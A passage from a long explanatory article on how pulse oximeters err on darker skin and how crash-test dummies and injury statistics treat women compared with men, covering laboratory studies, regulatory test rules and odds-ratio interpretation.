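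Splitting the groups further leaves few people in each subgroup. Under the draft, each skin-tone group should be at least 40% women and at least 40% men, so a study could include 15 women with dark skin, and the interval for them would be about ±0.8 points. The draft sets no limit on the difference between the sexes.

### The average man

A larger sample gives a better estimate of the average, but the average may still describe nobody. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, a US Air Force lieutenant, compared 4,063 flying personnel on ten measurements useful for designing clothes and found no one who was average on all ten. Hertzberg, Churchill and Daniels later published the whole survey, which covered 132 measurements, in *Anthropometry Of Flying Personnel* (1954).

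Daniels counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within 0.3 SD of the mean, with the limits rounded to whole centimetres. For height this meant 174 to 178 cm. He admitted that any such band is arbitrary, but defended his on the grounds that it includes the middle 25 to 30% of men on any one measurement and, for most measurements, is at least as wide as a full clothing size. He then removed everyone outside the band, one measurement at a time.

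The last column below is an illustration. It multiplies the actual share of men inside each band, as if the measurements were unrelated.

| Measurement | Average on this one | Average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
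| Hips | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

The result of zero is less surprising than it sounds. If 30% of men fell in the band each time and the measurements were unrelated, the expected number left would be 4,063 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.02. Real measurements are correlated, since tall men tend to have long arms, so two men remained after nine measurements when we would expect far fewer than one if the measurements were unrelated. If they had been perfectly correlated, roughly a thousand men would have passed all ten. Daniels's data were much closer to the unrelated case.

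The result of exactly zero depends on how wide a band counts as average. With a band of one SD either way, about 89 men, or 2% of the sample, would pass if the measurements were unrelated. *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* repeated the exercise on modern military and civilian data with a slightly changed method and found a few average people. The highest count was three, all men, in a military sample that combined both sexes. All the women in that sample had been eliminated by the sixth measurement, so the pooled average fitted women even less well than men.

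Daniels showed that almost nobody is average in many ways at once, but whether a design for the average man fails depends on the product. He pointed out that a doorway as high as the average man would make half of men stoop, and that one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% through. An overly tall doorway does little harm, but a coat that fits a large man doesn't fit a small one. A crash dummy with average height and weight is a useful test body if belts and airbags tolerate variation in everything else, and we can't tell from Daniels's data whether they do.

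In his note, Daniels recommends using the range of each measurement, and offers engineers custom solutions when several measurements matter at once. He doesn't mention an adjustable cockpit, though popular accounts say the Air Force responded with adjustable seats and pedals. Later US military surveys listed adjustable equipment among the reasons for measuring people, so the idea took hold, whether or not the note was the cause. For an oximeter, the equivalent of adjustable equipment would be a correction for each patient's skin tone.

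### Three rules for combining groups

Pulse oximeter errors in either direction do harm. When the device misses low blood oxygen, a patient goes without the extra oxygen they need. Martin and colleagues note that a false alarm may lead to unnecessary oxygen and other treatment. Regulators therefore have to decide how much of each error to accept, and for which patients.

The next illustration also uses invented inputs. Patients with a true saturation of 90% need help and patients at 94% do not. The alarm sounds at a reading of 92% or lower unless the table gives another cut-off. Random error again has an SD of 2 points, and 15% of patients have darker skin. Each pair of figures gives lighter skin first. The devices face three rules:

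- Average: the device may miss at most 25% of all low patients.
- Worst group: it may miss at most 25% of low patients in either group.
- Equal error rates: the two groups' miss rates must be within 5 points of each other.

| Device | Missed | False alarms | Average | Worst group | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% / 50% | 16% / 2% | pass | fail | fail |
| Original, alarm at 94% | 2% / 16% | 50% / 16% | pass | pass | fail |
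| Original, recalibrated on equal numbers from both groups | 7% / 31% | 31% / 7% | pass | fail | fail |
| Reads 2 points high on everyone | 50% / 50% | 2% / 2% | fail | fail | pass |
| No bias in either group | 16% / 16% | 16% / 16% | pass | pass | pass |

The average rule accepts the original device. A reasonable defence of the rule is that it counts every patient equally. Among 1,000 patients with low oxygen, the device would miss 135 with lighter skin and 75 with darker skin, so an engineer who wanted to reduce the total might sensibly work on the larger group. But the verdict depends on the mix of patients, and the same device would fail if more than about 27% of them had darker skin. Similarly, when developers pool human preferences to train an AI system, the result depends on whom they ask.

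Pooled ARMS can even be better for the less equal device. Recalibrating on equal numbers from both groups moves the bias to −1 and +1, which gives both groups an ARMS of 2.24. The original device has a lower, and so better, pooled ARMS of 2.14, although it misses half of the darker-skinned patients and the recalibrated device misses 31%. Benner and colleagues similarly note that changing the calibration group only changes whose readings are wrong. Calibrating mostly on dark skin would produce more false alarms for people with light skin.

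The original fails the worst-group rule but passes with the alarm raised to 94%. The darker-skinned patients then get the protection that lighter-skinned patients had before, but half of the lighter-skinned patients who are well now set off the alarm. In the intensive-care data of Martin and colleagues, 16% of arterial measurements were 92% or lower. If the same share of patients in the illustration were low, raising the cut-off would cause about ten extra false alarms for each miss it avoided. That could be worthwhile at home, where a false alarm might mean a phone call, but not on a ward where nurses already hear too many alarms.

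A worst-group rule also needs a decent sample in every group, or the result will depend too much on chance. If a sound device has a 5% chance of failing the test in each group, it has a 14% chance of failing in at least one of three groups and a 40% chance with ten. The rule protects only the groups that somebody thought to test. US crash rules require a car to pass with every dummy, but none of the dummies represents a woman of average size.

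Under the equal-error rule, the original fails and a device that misses half of everybody passes. The standard objection to requiring only equality is that a maker can comply by making the product worse for the better-off group. The original would also fail under the FDA's draft because of its 2-point gap in bias at this saturation. But a device that read 2 points high on everyone would have no gap and an ARMS of 2.83, so it could pass in a large enough trial. Groups can also have unequal misses within the draft's gap limit. A 1.5-point gap in the example would mean misses of 16% and 40%, and Martin and colleagues suggest that stricter limits may be needed.

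Subtracting 2 points from the reading whenever the patient has darker skin would turn the original into the unbiased device in the last row, which all the rules accept. This correction works here only because the random error is the same in both groups. If the error had an SD of 2.5 points on darker skin, the corrected device would miss 21% of darker-skinned patients and 16% of the others. Raising the cut-off for darker-skinned patients to 92.5% would reduce their misses to 16%, but their false alarm rate would then be 27%, compared with 16% for everyone else.

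Real readings seem to behave like this. In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022) used 218,000 pairs of readings from a US intensive-care database to test how well a cut-off would detect an SaO2 below 88%.

| Cut-off | Patients | Low oxygen detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | white | 30% | 2.5% |
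| 88.5% | Black | 22% | 2.8% |
| 90.5% | Black | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the cut-off for Black patients nearly equalised detection but widened the gap in false alarms, and no pair of cut-offs equalised both. For Asian patients, a shift of about one point gave roughly the same results as for white patients, though this was based on 20 times fewer readings.

Part of the extra spread may arise because the hospitals recorded race, not skin colour, and people recorded as Black have a wide range of skin tones. If bias depends on pigment, grouping them together widens the spread of the bias, and a correction based on measured skin tone might do better than one based on race. Patwari and colleagues also suggest that melanin weakens the red light signal, which would add random error that no correction could remove.

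Reducing the error would avoid the trade-off. Benner and colleagues attribute the error to the lamps, which emit a band of wavelengths that melanin shifts as the light passes through the skin. They calculate that single-wavelength light would cut occult hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients, which would satisfy all three rules. But they based this on a straight line through two points, one for the average melanin level and error of Black people and one for those of white people, extended to skin with no melanin. The estimate is a reason to build and test such a device, but it doesn't show that the device would work that well.

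## Laboratory tests on different bodies and skin tones

Estimates like these start from measured errors, and the best-controlled measurements come from laboratories. A researcher can hold a volunteer's blood oxygen at 70% for two minutes and compare several oximeters on the same hand. An engineer can repeat one crash on a sled and change only the dummy. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the body or the device must be the cause. These tests leave out illness, unusual seating positions and anything else the researchers did not vary.

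### Oximeters on volunteers with low oxygen

Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005), tested three finger oximeters on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. The volunteers breathed a mixture of air, nitrogen and carbon dioxide through a mouthpiece. A computer estimated their oxygen saturation from each exhaled breath, so an operator could quickly bring each volunteer to a chosen level and hold it for two or three minutes. The levels went down to 60%, lower than manufacturers usually go when calibrating a device.

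At a true saturation of 60–70%, the oximeters read 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin, averaged over the three devices. The gap between dark and light skin was 2.35 points for the Nonin device, 3.38 for the Novametrix and 4.30 for the Nellcor. It grew roughly in proportion to the drop in saturation, and was statistically significant at every level for the Nellcor but only below 70% for the Nonin.

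The errors were no more scattered on dark skin than on light skin. Unequal scatter would make a correction for skin tone less reliable, so a correction would probably have worked better on these volunteers than the race-based cut-offs did on hospital patients. The critical-care website EMCrit calls the study rigorous but notes that most of the volunteers were men and all had either very light or very dark skin.

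Feiner and colleagues followed it with *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007), which tested three oximeters on 36 volunteers with a range of skin tones, 17 of them women. Each oximeter was tried with a clip and with a disposable adhesive sensor. The table gives the average error in percentage points at a true saturation of 70–80%.

| Oximeter | Clip | Adhesive sensor |
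|---|---|---|
| Masimo Radical | +2.61 | −1.58 |
| Nellcor N-595 | +2.59 | +3.60 |
| Nonin 9700 | −0.60 | +2.43 |

Changing the sensor moved the Masimo's average by more than four points, about as much as skin tone had moved the worst device in 2005. On dark-skinned volunteers with low oxygen, different instruments disagreed by up to 10 points. Nonin's *Clinical Evidence* presents the clip figures as those for dark skin and gives their standard deviations. From these, ARMS on dark skin works out at about 1.5 for Nonin's own clip, 3.7 for the Nellcor and 4.0 for the Masimo. Nonin has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the results suggest that a hospital could already buy a sensor that worked well on dark skin in 2007, if it knew which one to choose.

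The Open Oximetry project, which involves the UCSF laboratory, now publishes this kind of comparison. According to *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* (2025), it collects all its data prospectively, with the same protocols for every device. *Comparing pulse oximeter performance using a common functional tester* describes groups of at least 24 volunteers aged 18 to 45, with over 40% of each sex and at least a quarter in each of the light, medium and dark skin-tone categories. Researchers assign these categories using both the Monk scale and a colour meter.

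Testers need a meter to measure skin tone because judging it by eye is unreliable. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, researchers often rated volunteers as darkly pigmented whose meter readings were not in the dark range. Nine of the study's 11 inexpensive devices performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest, and five had an ARMS (root-mean-square error) above 3%.

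The project's largest comparison so far is the preprint *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), which evaluated 34 oximeters under the existing rules and the versions the researchers then expected from ISO and the FDA.

| Rule | Devices that passed, of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO 2017 (ARMS of 4% or less) | 28 |
| FDA 2013 (ARMS of 3% or less) | 22 |
| Expected ISO rule, with a limit on the skin-tone gap | 21 |
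| Expected FDA rule, with a limit on the skin-tone gap | 1 |

Eleven of the 34 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers also simulated drawing different groups of volunteers, and 18 devices, more than half, could pass or fail depending on who was in the group.

The 33 devices that did not pass under the expected FDA rule are not necessarily bad. These results came from groups of 24, far fewer than the FDA's draft recommends, and more devices passed when the groups were larger. The evidence for the gap limits is also weak. In a commentary reprinted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues write that the FDA based the limits largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. Lipnick works at the UCSF laboratory.

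*Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* reports a contrary result from nine studies of a single device, with more than 10,000 data points. The gap between dark and light skin was 0.28 points at a saturation of 70–80%, and ARMS did not differ significantly. This fits the Open Oximetry finding that only some models have the problem. Tekwe and colleagues used Open Oximetry data and several cut-offs and found about three times the odds of missed low oxygen in people with dark skin, but they were probably averaging over good and poor devices.

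### How melanin shifts the reading

If each lamp in an oximeter emitted a single wavelength, the skin pigment melanin would dim the pulsing and steady parts of the light by the same fraction, and dividing one part by the other would cancel out melanin's effect.

The LEDs in ordinary oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this longer red light less, so each heartbeat changes the red signal by less than it did in the volunteers whose readings set the calibration curve. This makes R, the ratio of the red signal to the infrared signal, too low, and the oximeter overestimates oxygen saturation.

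A simple textbook calibration line, SpO2 = 110 − 25R, shows why the error grows as oxygen falls. Suppose melanin lowers R by 3% (an invented figure). At a true saturation of 90%, R is 0.776 instead of 0.8, so the device shows 90.6%. At 70%, R is 1.552 instead of 1.6, so the device shows 71.2%. The error doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, the kind of pattern Bickler and colleagues measured.

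Several recent experiments fit this account. In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) simulated oximeters with different light sources. The calibration curve depended on melanin when the source was an LED, but not when it was a single-wavelength laser. However, they modelled melanin as a filter on the surface of the tissue, and the effect of such a filter always cancels out with a single wavelength. The laser result follows almost directly from that assumption, so it needs checking on people.

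*Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot study of a prototype laser device. As oxygen fell, the gap between readings on dark and light skin widened with LEDs but hardly changed with lasers. At low saturation, the laser device read slightly higher on light skin, which could be due to chance or to too little light reaching the detector through dark skin. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen, so the device would show a smaller fall than had happened.

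Other simulations point to plain absorption of red light. In *Analysis of the Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Oxygen Saturation*, Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2025) calculated that darker skin reduces the intensity of reflected light by 3–4% at 660 nanometres and by less than 0.2% at 940. They conclude that this alters the ratio, but it would do so only if the dimming affected the pulsing and steady parts of the signal differently, which the intensity figures alone cannot show. According to *Monte Carlo Simulation of the Effect of Melanin Concentration on Light–Tissue Interactions*, reflectance sensors may have a particular problem because the light takes a shorter path, with more of it near the surface, where the melanin is.

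The LED account also seems to predict a gap in more models than show one. Nearly all oximeters use LEDs, so nearly all should read higher on dark skin than on light, however their makers calibrated them. The models without a gap may have LEDs that emit a narrower band of wavelengths or a different sensor layout, or groups of 24 people may have been too small to reveal a gap. Lipnick and colleagues write that researchers don't agree on how skin interacts with oximeters or why only some oximeters appear to be affected.

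A manufacturer could also calibrate the device to each wearer. HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones* reports that one such oximeter, ChromaSense, came within 1.4% of a standard oximeter in 50 people. This is weak evidence because those people had normal saturation, where skin tone affects readings least. The UCSF laboratory has since tested the device on volunteers at saturations down to 70%.

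### Cold hands

Poor circulation weakens the pulsing signal, an effect researchers can measure in a laboratory. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2024) tested two common hospital oximeters on 146 healthy volunteers, 43 of whom had dark skin. The study recorded the perfusion index, the percentage of the infrared light that varies with the pulse, and counted anything below 1% as low. It looked for missed cases, in which the true saturation was below 88% but the oximeter showed 92–96%.

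With low perfusion, the rate of missed cases was 1.1% for light skin, 8.2% for medium and 21.1% for dark. The average error rose with poor perfusion on all skin tones, but it rose with falling oxygen only on medium and dark skin. A study that kept everyone's hands at the same comfortable temperature would have missed most of this. The researchers suggest that dark skin combined with poor circulation probably explains the racial differences in hospital records. That is plausible, but they tested healthy people with a weak pulse in one finger, not patients in shock.

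Pulse oximeter makers often warm volunteers' hands to strengthen the signal. Lipnick and colleagues argue that this may make devices perform better in tests than they do in hospital, and that some data suggest it could hide differences between skin tones. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks makers to report the range of pulse strength in their volunteers but does not ban warming. Testing on patients instead would be difficult, because few patients in well-equipped hospitals have oxygen levels that are both low and stable.

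The laboratories also disagree about whether sex is related to oximeter errors. Feiner and colleagues found in 2007 that it helped to predict errors at low saturation, but the 2024 study, with four times as many volunteers, found no relation.

### Why the early findings changed so little

By 2007 there was good evidence of a bias on dark skin, but in 2013 the FDA still asked for only two dark-skinned volunteers. One reason is probably that the largest errors occurred where they seemed least likely to affect treatment. If a patient's saturation is 65% and the display shows 69%, any doctor will give oxygen. Feiner and colleagues warned about patients with saturations below 80% and called for further study in the relevant populations. That warning would not have seemed relevant to a nurse deciding whether 92% was low enough to act on.

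Researchers also reported the problem mainly as an average error. An error of a point or so puts some patients on the wrong side of a cut-off, but it sounds harmless if no one counts them.

Earlier studies had also been reassuring, and a doctor reading the research in 2005 could reasonably have thought the matter minor. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a 1985 study of 31 "pigmented patients" in which readings closely matched blood samples. In another study, with 15 Black patients among 152, the bias was statistically significant but clinically insignificant, and one of the two oximeters was more accurate on the Black patients. A third found no significant difference, but only 4 of its 21 patients had pigmented skin. In a laboratory test of 187 people, ear oximeters were slightly less accurate on darker skin.

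The last reason is that an error measured on volunteers does not show that anyone was harmed. APSF, a US foundation for anaesthesia patient safety, notes that laboratory studies had documented a bias, but a smaller one than a hospital study found in 2020. The hospital study prompted much more action than the laboratory work had. It also came out during the Covid-19 pandemic, when far more people depended on oximeters, so it is hard to say how much of the response was due to its timing.

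### Comparing dummies with donated bodies

To check how lifelike a dummy is, crash researchers compare it with bodies that people donated to science. They deliver the same blow to the bodies and the dummy and record forces and deflections over time. NHTSA then computes a score that is, roughly, the dummy's distance from the average body divided by the standard deviation among the bodies. A score of 1 means that the dummy differs from the average about as much as bodies typically differ from one another. The target is below 2. Hutter and colleagues give these scores for the old and new small female dummies:

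| Body region | Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The old dummy performs worst at the chest, where seat belts apply much of their restraining force. THOR-05F also has more sensors there. It measures deflection separately on the left and right of the lower chest, which is useful because a shoulder belt crosses the body diagonally.

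Part of the new dummy's chest score still depends on data from men. Engineers compared its upper chest with the bodies of six small women, and it scored between 1.70 and 1.89, where a lower score means a closer match. They compared its lower chest with scaled-down data, published in 1997, from the bodies of seven mid-sized men, and it scored 1.51 for force and 0.48 for deflection. The new dummy's chest therefore got its best result for resembling a scaled-down man, which was the objection to the old dummy. All the scores come from tests on one body region at a time, and whole-body sled tests were still under way in January 2026.

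A lifelike dummy must also be durable. The first THOR-05F design did well in the front seat in six full crash tests, three at 30 km/h and three at 56 km/h. According to NHTSA, it then failed in a rear-seat sled test at 56 km/h, in which ribs bent permanently, sensors broke and data were lost. The belts in that test had neither a pretensioner, which tightens the belt at the start of a crash, nor a load limiter, which lets it out when the force on the chest gets too high.

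Engineers changed the chest's materials, shape and sensor positions and repeated the rear-seat test. This time there was no significant damage, and the distances between measured points on the ribs changed by less than 3 mm. The redesign made the chest slightly less lifelike, moving its score from 1.4 to 1.5, because softer ribs behave more like human ones but break more easily. The change still seems worthwhile, since a dummy that works only in the front seat would leave regulators without results for women who sit in the back.

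The engineers then ran 570 tests to see whether different copies of the dummy give the same results. They repeated 19 types of blow five times in each of six series, using three dummies and four laboratories. They calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. It was below 10% for every measurement and highest, at 9.5%, for the blow to the face. These tests show that the dummy is consistent, but they don't measure how closely it resembles a woman. Each new dummy must respond within 10% of the average, so two acceptable dummies could differ noticeably.

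*Restrained Male and Female Occupants in Frontal Crashes* (Parenteau, Zuby and colleagues, 2013) compared the existing male and small female dummies in two IIHS tests in which the front corner of a 2008 Ford Fusion hit a rigid barrier at about 64 km/h. It expressed each reading as a share of that dummy's own limit. The small female dummy was generally closer to its limits, especially at the neck. As the frontal airbag filled, the female dummy's head struck its outer edge and was pushed sideways, whereas the male dummy's head missed that airbag.

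This was only one pair of tests, and the two crashes were not perfectly matched. The female dummy's car had a lengthwise speed change of 45 km/h, compared with 39.6 km/h for the male dummy's, so its crash was more severe. Many of the female dummy's injury limits also came from scaling. Older NHTSA tests show how much the car matters. In 60 km/h crashes, the female dummy's neck score ranged from 0.62 times the male's for a passenger in one model to 5.5 times the male's for the driver of another.

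### Average-sized dummies in rear impacts

The small female dummy represents a woman who is also very small, so tests with it can't separate the effects of sex and size. To separate them, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson compared dummies representing an average-sized woman and an average-sized man. They chose the seats of the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4 because, in real crashes, each had protected women's and men's necks differently. In a sled test simulating a rear impact at 16 km/h, the two dummies moved noticeably differently. The researchers concluded that tests with one sex cannot show how the other would respond.

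Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, give more detail on the Saab. Its head restraint moves when the car is hit from behind, and in real crashes it had reduced whiplash more for men than for women. They ran six sled tests and calculated the neck injury criterion, or NIC:

NIC = 0.2 × a + v²

Here a and v are the acceleration and speed of the base of the neck relative to the head, in metres and seconds. The 0.2 is a neck length in metres and is the same for everybody. Both dummies scored well below the recommended limit of 15. However, a related score for protraction, in which the head moves forward relative to the body, was almost twice as high for the female dummy. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the restraint pushes an average woman's head forward.

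The difference appeared only because the researchers changed what they measured as well as adding a female dummy, which would have passed the usual test. The match with real injuries is encouraging but limited evidence, because they knew each seat's injury record before they started. Predicting the record of a seat nobody had yet studied would be a stronger test.

### Simulated women and men

Computer models of the body can be run through many more crashes. In *Comparison of Injury Predictors and Kinematics of Human Body Models*, Klug, Ressi and colleagues used a female and a male model that differ only in shape and mass distribution. Engineers made the average male model by reshaping the average female one, the reverse of the usual order. Klug and colleagues also explain why no physical dummy of the average woman exists for frontal crashes. The study that defined the body sizes of today's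 dummies recommended one, but it was dropped for lack of funding.

They ran each model through 27 frontal and 6 side crashes with different belt and airbag settings, and also simulated rear impacts and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The table shows some of the injury risks. The differences between models went in both directions.

| Simulated crash | Injury | Average woman | Average man |
|---|---|---|---|
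| Head-on, softest belt and airbag | three or more broken ribs | 18% | 93% |
| Oblique, far side | three or more broken ribs | 5% or less | 12–25% |
| Oblique, far side | right thigh bone, near the hip | 15–68% | below 5% |
| Side, average intrusion, soft airbag | three or more broken ribs | 7% | 38% |
| Side, deep intrusion, firmer airbag | three or more broken ribs | 28–46% | about 8% |
| Side, all settings | skull fracture | 9–13% | below 4% |
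| Pedestrian hit by a saloon car | thigh bone, near the hip | 89–100% | 6–13% |

The head-on crashes show most clearly how a default user can affect a design. A firmer belt and airbag reduced the man's risk of broken ribs but raised the woman's. An engineer who tuned them for the male dummy would have made the car worse for an average woman, and no test would have revealed it. Klug and colleagues see this as a case for restraints that adapt to the occupant.

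In the simulated rear impacts, the woman's NIC was higher than the man's at every headrest height, ranging from 15.4 to 22.9 against his 6.9 to 13.3. With a limit of 15, the man would have passed at every height and the woman at none. In the Saab tests, both dummies were well below that limit, but the seats were different. Testers also use the limit with dummies, so it may not suit a simulated body. Klug and colleagues say their main difficulty was finding a measure that predicts whiplash.

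The two models have identical tissue, so the differences between them come entirely from shape and mass. But if women's bones are weaker on average, as Eppinger and colleagues assumed when they set the small female's chest limit, the simulations understate women's risk. The models are also seated where people of their size typically sit, which leaves out women who pull their seats right up to the wheel. Klug and colleagues say their results cannot be compared directly with real crash outcomes, which also depend on how often women and men have each type of crash and which cars they are in.

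## Injury and hospital records

Women and men drive different cars and have different crashes. Researchers who compare their injuries must choose which of these differences to adjust for before they attribute the rest of the gap to the body or the car's design. Their choices vary, which is one reason published estimates range from no gap to more than double the odds of injury. Hospital records are easier to interpret because a blood sample shows what the oximeter should have displayed, but a similar problem arises when researchers ask whether the errors harmed patients.

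### Where the 73% figure comes from

Most American estimates rely on a federal survey of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Technicians investigate about 4,000 of these a year and record the damage, the belts and airbags, and each person's injuries. In 2011 Bose and colleagues reported that belted women drivers had 47% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in comparable crashes. A 2019 study by Forman and colleagues produced the figure that became famous. According to the University of Virginia, where they work, belted women had 73% greater odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than belted men. The study controlled for crash severity, age, height, body mass index (BMI) and the car's model year.

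The Royal Statistical Society chose the result as one of its international statistics of the year. Samarrai, announcing this for the university, reported the result correctly in the text, but the photo caption stated that women were 73% more likely to be injured, with no mention of seat belts or serious injury. Consumer Reports cited the result alongside an older NHTSA estimate that a belted woman in the front seat is 17% more likely than a man to die in a crash. Most of the vehicles used for that estimate had no airbags, and NHTSA has since found a smaller gap in newer cars.

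If 20 people in 100 are injured, the risk of injury is 20% and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when the injury is rare and exaggerates it when the injury is common. Based on NHTSA's national totals, about 2.5% of men in frontal crashes suffer a serious injury, so 73% higher odds means about 70% higher risk. If 40% of men suffered one, the same odds ratio would mean only 34% higher risk. Calling the 73% an increase in risk is therefore a small error. Omitting the word "serious" is a larger one, because Forman and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.4 for injuries of at least moderate severity (AIS 2+) and 3.8 for ankle injuries.

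### Limiting the comparison to similar crashes

Forman and colleagues measured crash severity by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the crash. When two vehicles collide head-on and come to rest against each other, the delta-v of vehicle 1 is

Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. If a 1,400 kg car and a 2,100 kg pickup meet at a closing speed of 80 km/h, the car's speed changes by 48 km/h and the pickup's by 32. Adjusting for delta-v therefore already removes part of the disadvantage of driving a light car. It leaves out other things, such as a tall pickup riding over the car's crash structure, or an older car's cabin giving way.

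Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), both at IIHS, argued in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* that differences in vehicles and crash types matter a great deal when comparing men's and women's injury risks. According to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), about 70% of the women in the survey crashed in cars, compared with about 60% of the men, while more than 20% of the men and less than 5% of the women crashed in pickups. Men also drove heavier vehicles within each class. In front-to-rear and front-to-side crashes, men were more often driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is safer.

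Before accounting for differences between crashes, Brumbelow and Jermakian found that women in frontal crashes were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. They then kept only crashes in which a front airbag had deployed and that were "compatible", meaning single-vehicle crashes and those in which a difference in size or weight would not have mattered much. The odds ratio for moderate or worse injury fell to 2.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.42 to 3.51. For serious injuries other than to the arms and legs, it fell to 0.98, which means essentially no gap. Most of the remaining gap was in leg injuries, and women were still more than two and a half times as likely to have a moderate one.

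IIHS described this as a gap that mostly disappears, which is fair for serious injuries to the head and trunk, but women's excess odds of moderate injury shrank by only about two-fifths. The 0.98 estimate is also imprecise. Its interval runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so it is consistent with women having nearly 70% higher odds of serious injury in these crashes. It also excludes arm and leg injuries, so it can't be compared directly with Forman and colleagues' 73%, which includes them. In side crashes, Brumbelow and Jermakian found no significant difference between the sexes, though there were too few such crashes to analyze the compatible ones separately.

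In the same study, a good IIHS rating lowered women's odds of most injuries by at least as much as men's, even though IIHS used a male dummy in its frontal ratings tests. This counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that testing with a male dummy protects only men.

### NHTSA's 150 models

Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, took nearly the opposite approach. The NHTSA team kept everyone aged 13 or over, belted or not, in any seat, and adjusted statistically for differences instead of selecting similar crashes. They used crashes from 2000 to 2022 and defined 25 injury outcomes and six crash types. For each of the 150 combinations, they fitted a regression with about twenty factors besides sex, including delta-v, the two vehicles' relative weight, crushing of the cabin, belt use, height and BMI.

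Women had significantly higher odds of injury than men in 39 of the 150 models (26%), and men had significantly higher odds in none. Women's estimated odds were also higher in 81 of the other 111. Chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results in 150 tests, split between the sexes, so this pattern is hard to dismiss, although the models overlap (one crash type, for example, combines four of the others). The table gives women's odds relative to men's, with 95% confidence intervals.

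| Crash type | Share of occupants | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 60% | 1.46 (1.18–1.81) | 1.16 (0.94–1.45) | 0.82 (0.64–1.05) |
| Side, struck side | 14% | 1.05 (0.75–1.46) | 1.13 (0.76–1.67) | 1.12 (0.79–1.60) |
| Side, far side | 14% | 1.54 (0.94–2.52) | 1.13 (0.64–2.01) | 0.80 (0.51–1.26) |
| Rear | 8% | 1.26 (0.68–2.34) | 0.91 (0.41–2.03) | 0.78 (0.45–1.37) |
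| Rollover | 4% | 1.55 (1.06–2.27) | 1.61 (1.14–2.27) | 1.05 (0.72–1.53) |

Only 5 of the 75 side and rear models reached significance, but this does not show that women and men fare alike in those crashes. The estimate for moderate injury is higher in far-side crashes than in frontal ones, but the data are sparser and the interval is wider. The outcomes also leave out most whiplash, the injury at issue in the Saab tests, because doctors usually grade it as minor. The grade reflects the threat to life more than the lasting effects. According to *Sex-related disparities in vehicle crash injury and hemodynamics*, neck injuries are the ones that most often leave permanent impairment, and women have a higher risk of such impairment than men.

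NHTSA's press release described the results as "46% higher injury risk" in frontal crashes and 128% higher risk of foot and ankle injury. The report itself gives odds ratios, 1.46 and 2.28, and NHTSA called them "odds" in its report to Congress. The error in the press release is small. In Craig and colleagues' totals, 6.2% of men in frontal crashes had at least a moderate injury, so an odds ratio of 1.46 corresponds to about 42% higher risk. Foot and ankle injuries are rare enough that odds and risk are nearly the same.

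The foot and ankle result is the largest in frontal crashes. For chest injuries of at least moderate severity, the ratio is 1.01. The chest result fits poorly with a simple explanation based on bad dummies, because the chest is the part of the old small female dummy that least resembles a woman's body. It also conflicts with Forman and colleagues, who found significantly higher odds of broken ribs for women.

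Missing data may explain some of the disagreement. About 68% of the people in the sample lacked some information, and delta-v was missing for 47%. Craig and colleagues filled the gaps with values from other cases, a method called hot-deck imputation. Across all non-rollover crashes, the odds ratio for moderate injury was 1.39 with imputation and 1.85 without it. For foot and ankle injuries, it was 2.17 with imputation and 4.22 without it. If the borrowed values did not fully preserve the link between sex and injury, imputation would make a real difference look smaller. But the complete cases are less than a third of the sample and may be unusual. The choice of whether to impute changes the results about as much as the IIHS restriction to compatible crashes did.

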